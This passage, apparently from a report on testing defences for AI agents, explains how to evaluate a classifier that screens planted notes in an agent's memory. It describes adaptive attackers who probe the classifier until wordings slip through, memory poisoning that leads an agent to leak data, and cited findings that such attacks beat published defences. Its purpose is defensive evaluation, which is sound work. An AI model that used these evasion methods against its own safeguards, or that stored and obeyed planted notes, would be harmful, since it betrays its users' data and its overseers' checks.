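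Testers can also include some notes that no text-only classifier could sort into true and false. For an invented company, they might write two versions of an expense rule, one with a £200 limit and one with a £300 limit, then toss a coin to decide which is true and use the other as the attack. A classifier that sees only the text can't, on average, block more false notes than true ones. If it clearly does, the test has leaked which notes are false, perhaps through a difference in formatting.

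The results for these notes belong in a separate group. A test made up only of such notes would guarantee that the classifier failed, but it wouldn't show how often real attackers use them. The notes are mainly useful for checking for leaks and measuring whether the other defences stop attacks that the classifier can't.

### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Testing on a fixed set of new attacks can overstate protection, even if the set is large, because the average miss rate counts every wording equally, while an attacker can choose the wordings that work. If a classifier blocks 196 of 200 wordings, its miss rate is 2%. But an attacker with access to the same classifier can try all 200, find the four that get through and send only those, so the miss rate for that attacker's messages is 100%.

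According to Fomin, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and argues that fixed tests overstate robustness. Fomin says this also applies to his own method, since a classifier that does well on a withheld dataset may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

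An adaptive test must specify what the attacker knows. Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the assistant's system prompt, type of memory and tools, but has no access to the model's weights. The attacker never learns whether the assistant stored a note, and gets feedback only when stolen data arrives. The researchers justify assuming this much knowledge partly by noting that an attacker could build a similar assistant and practise on it. They measured success on cases that weren't used to develop the attacks, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the practice emails.

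A test of a classifier could work the same way. Each attacker would practise on a copy of the system, within fixed limits on time and attempts, and then use the finished attacks on an agent with different users and tasks. Testers should report the share of attackers who succeed, how many attempts they needed, and the success rate per message.

This makes a favourable result harder to establish, because each attacker now counts as one observation. If 10 independent attackers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share who would succeed is 26%. With 30 it is 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% again takes about 300. Automated attackers are cheaper than human ones, but their failures are correlated if they all use the same search method.

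### What would count in the classifier's favour

The strongest plausible result for a classifier would be an upper bound below the company's limit for both weak-signal attacks and commands from withheld families, with few false positives on real notes. Adaptive attackers with a realistic budget would also have to fail, and the agent would have to store many of the same attacks when it had no defence. If adding a source rule then made no measurable difference, the company would have good reason to think the classifier was enough.

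A classifier that reliably catches new commands might be enough for an agent that saves something only when explicitly told to, provided tests confirm that the agent ignores plain false statements. This could hold even if the classifier can't recognise false facts, but the same classifier could fail on an agent that saves whatever looks useful. It might also be enough against mass-produced promotional links, if it screens the user messages that contain them, but not against an attacker who targets one person.

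Any such result applies only to the version tested. The company should repeat the test when it retrains the classifier, changes the underlying model or lets the agent save more freely. Even if the system stays the same, the test needs new attacks, because attackers learn new strategies and developers may train on old test sets. The company could freeze the classifier and have new people write attacks every few months. If the miss rate stays below the limit, the company has evidence that the protection lasts at least that long. If the rate exceeds the limit, the company can retrain the classifier, but it has to withhold new attack families from training and start the test again.
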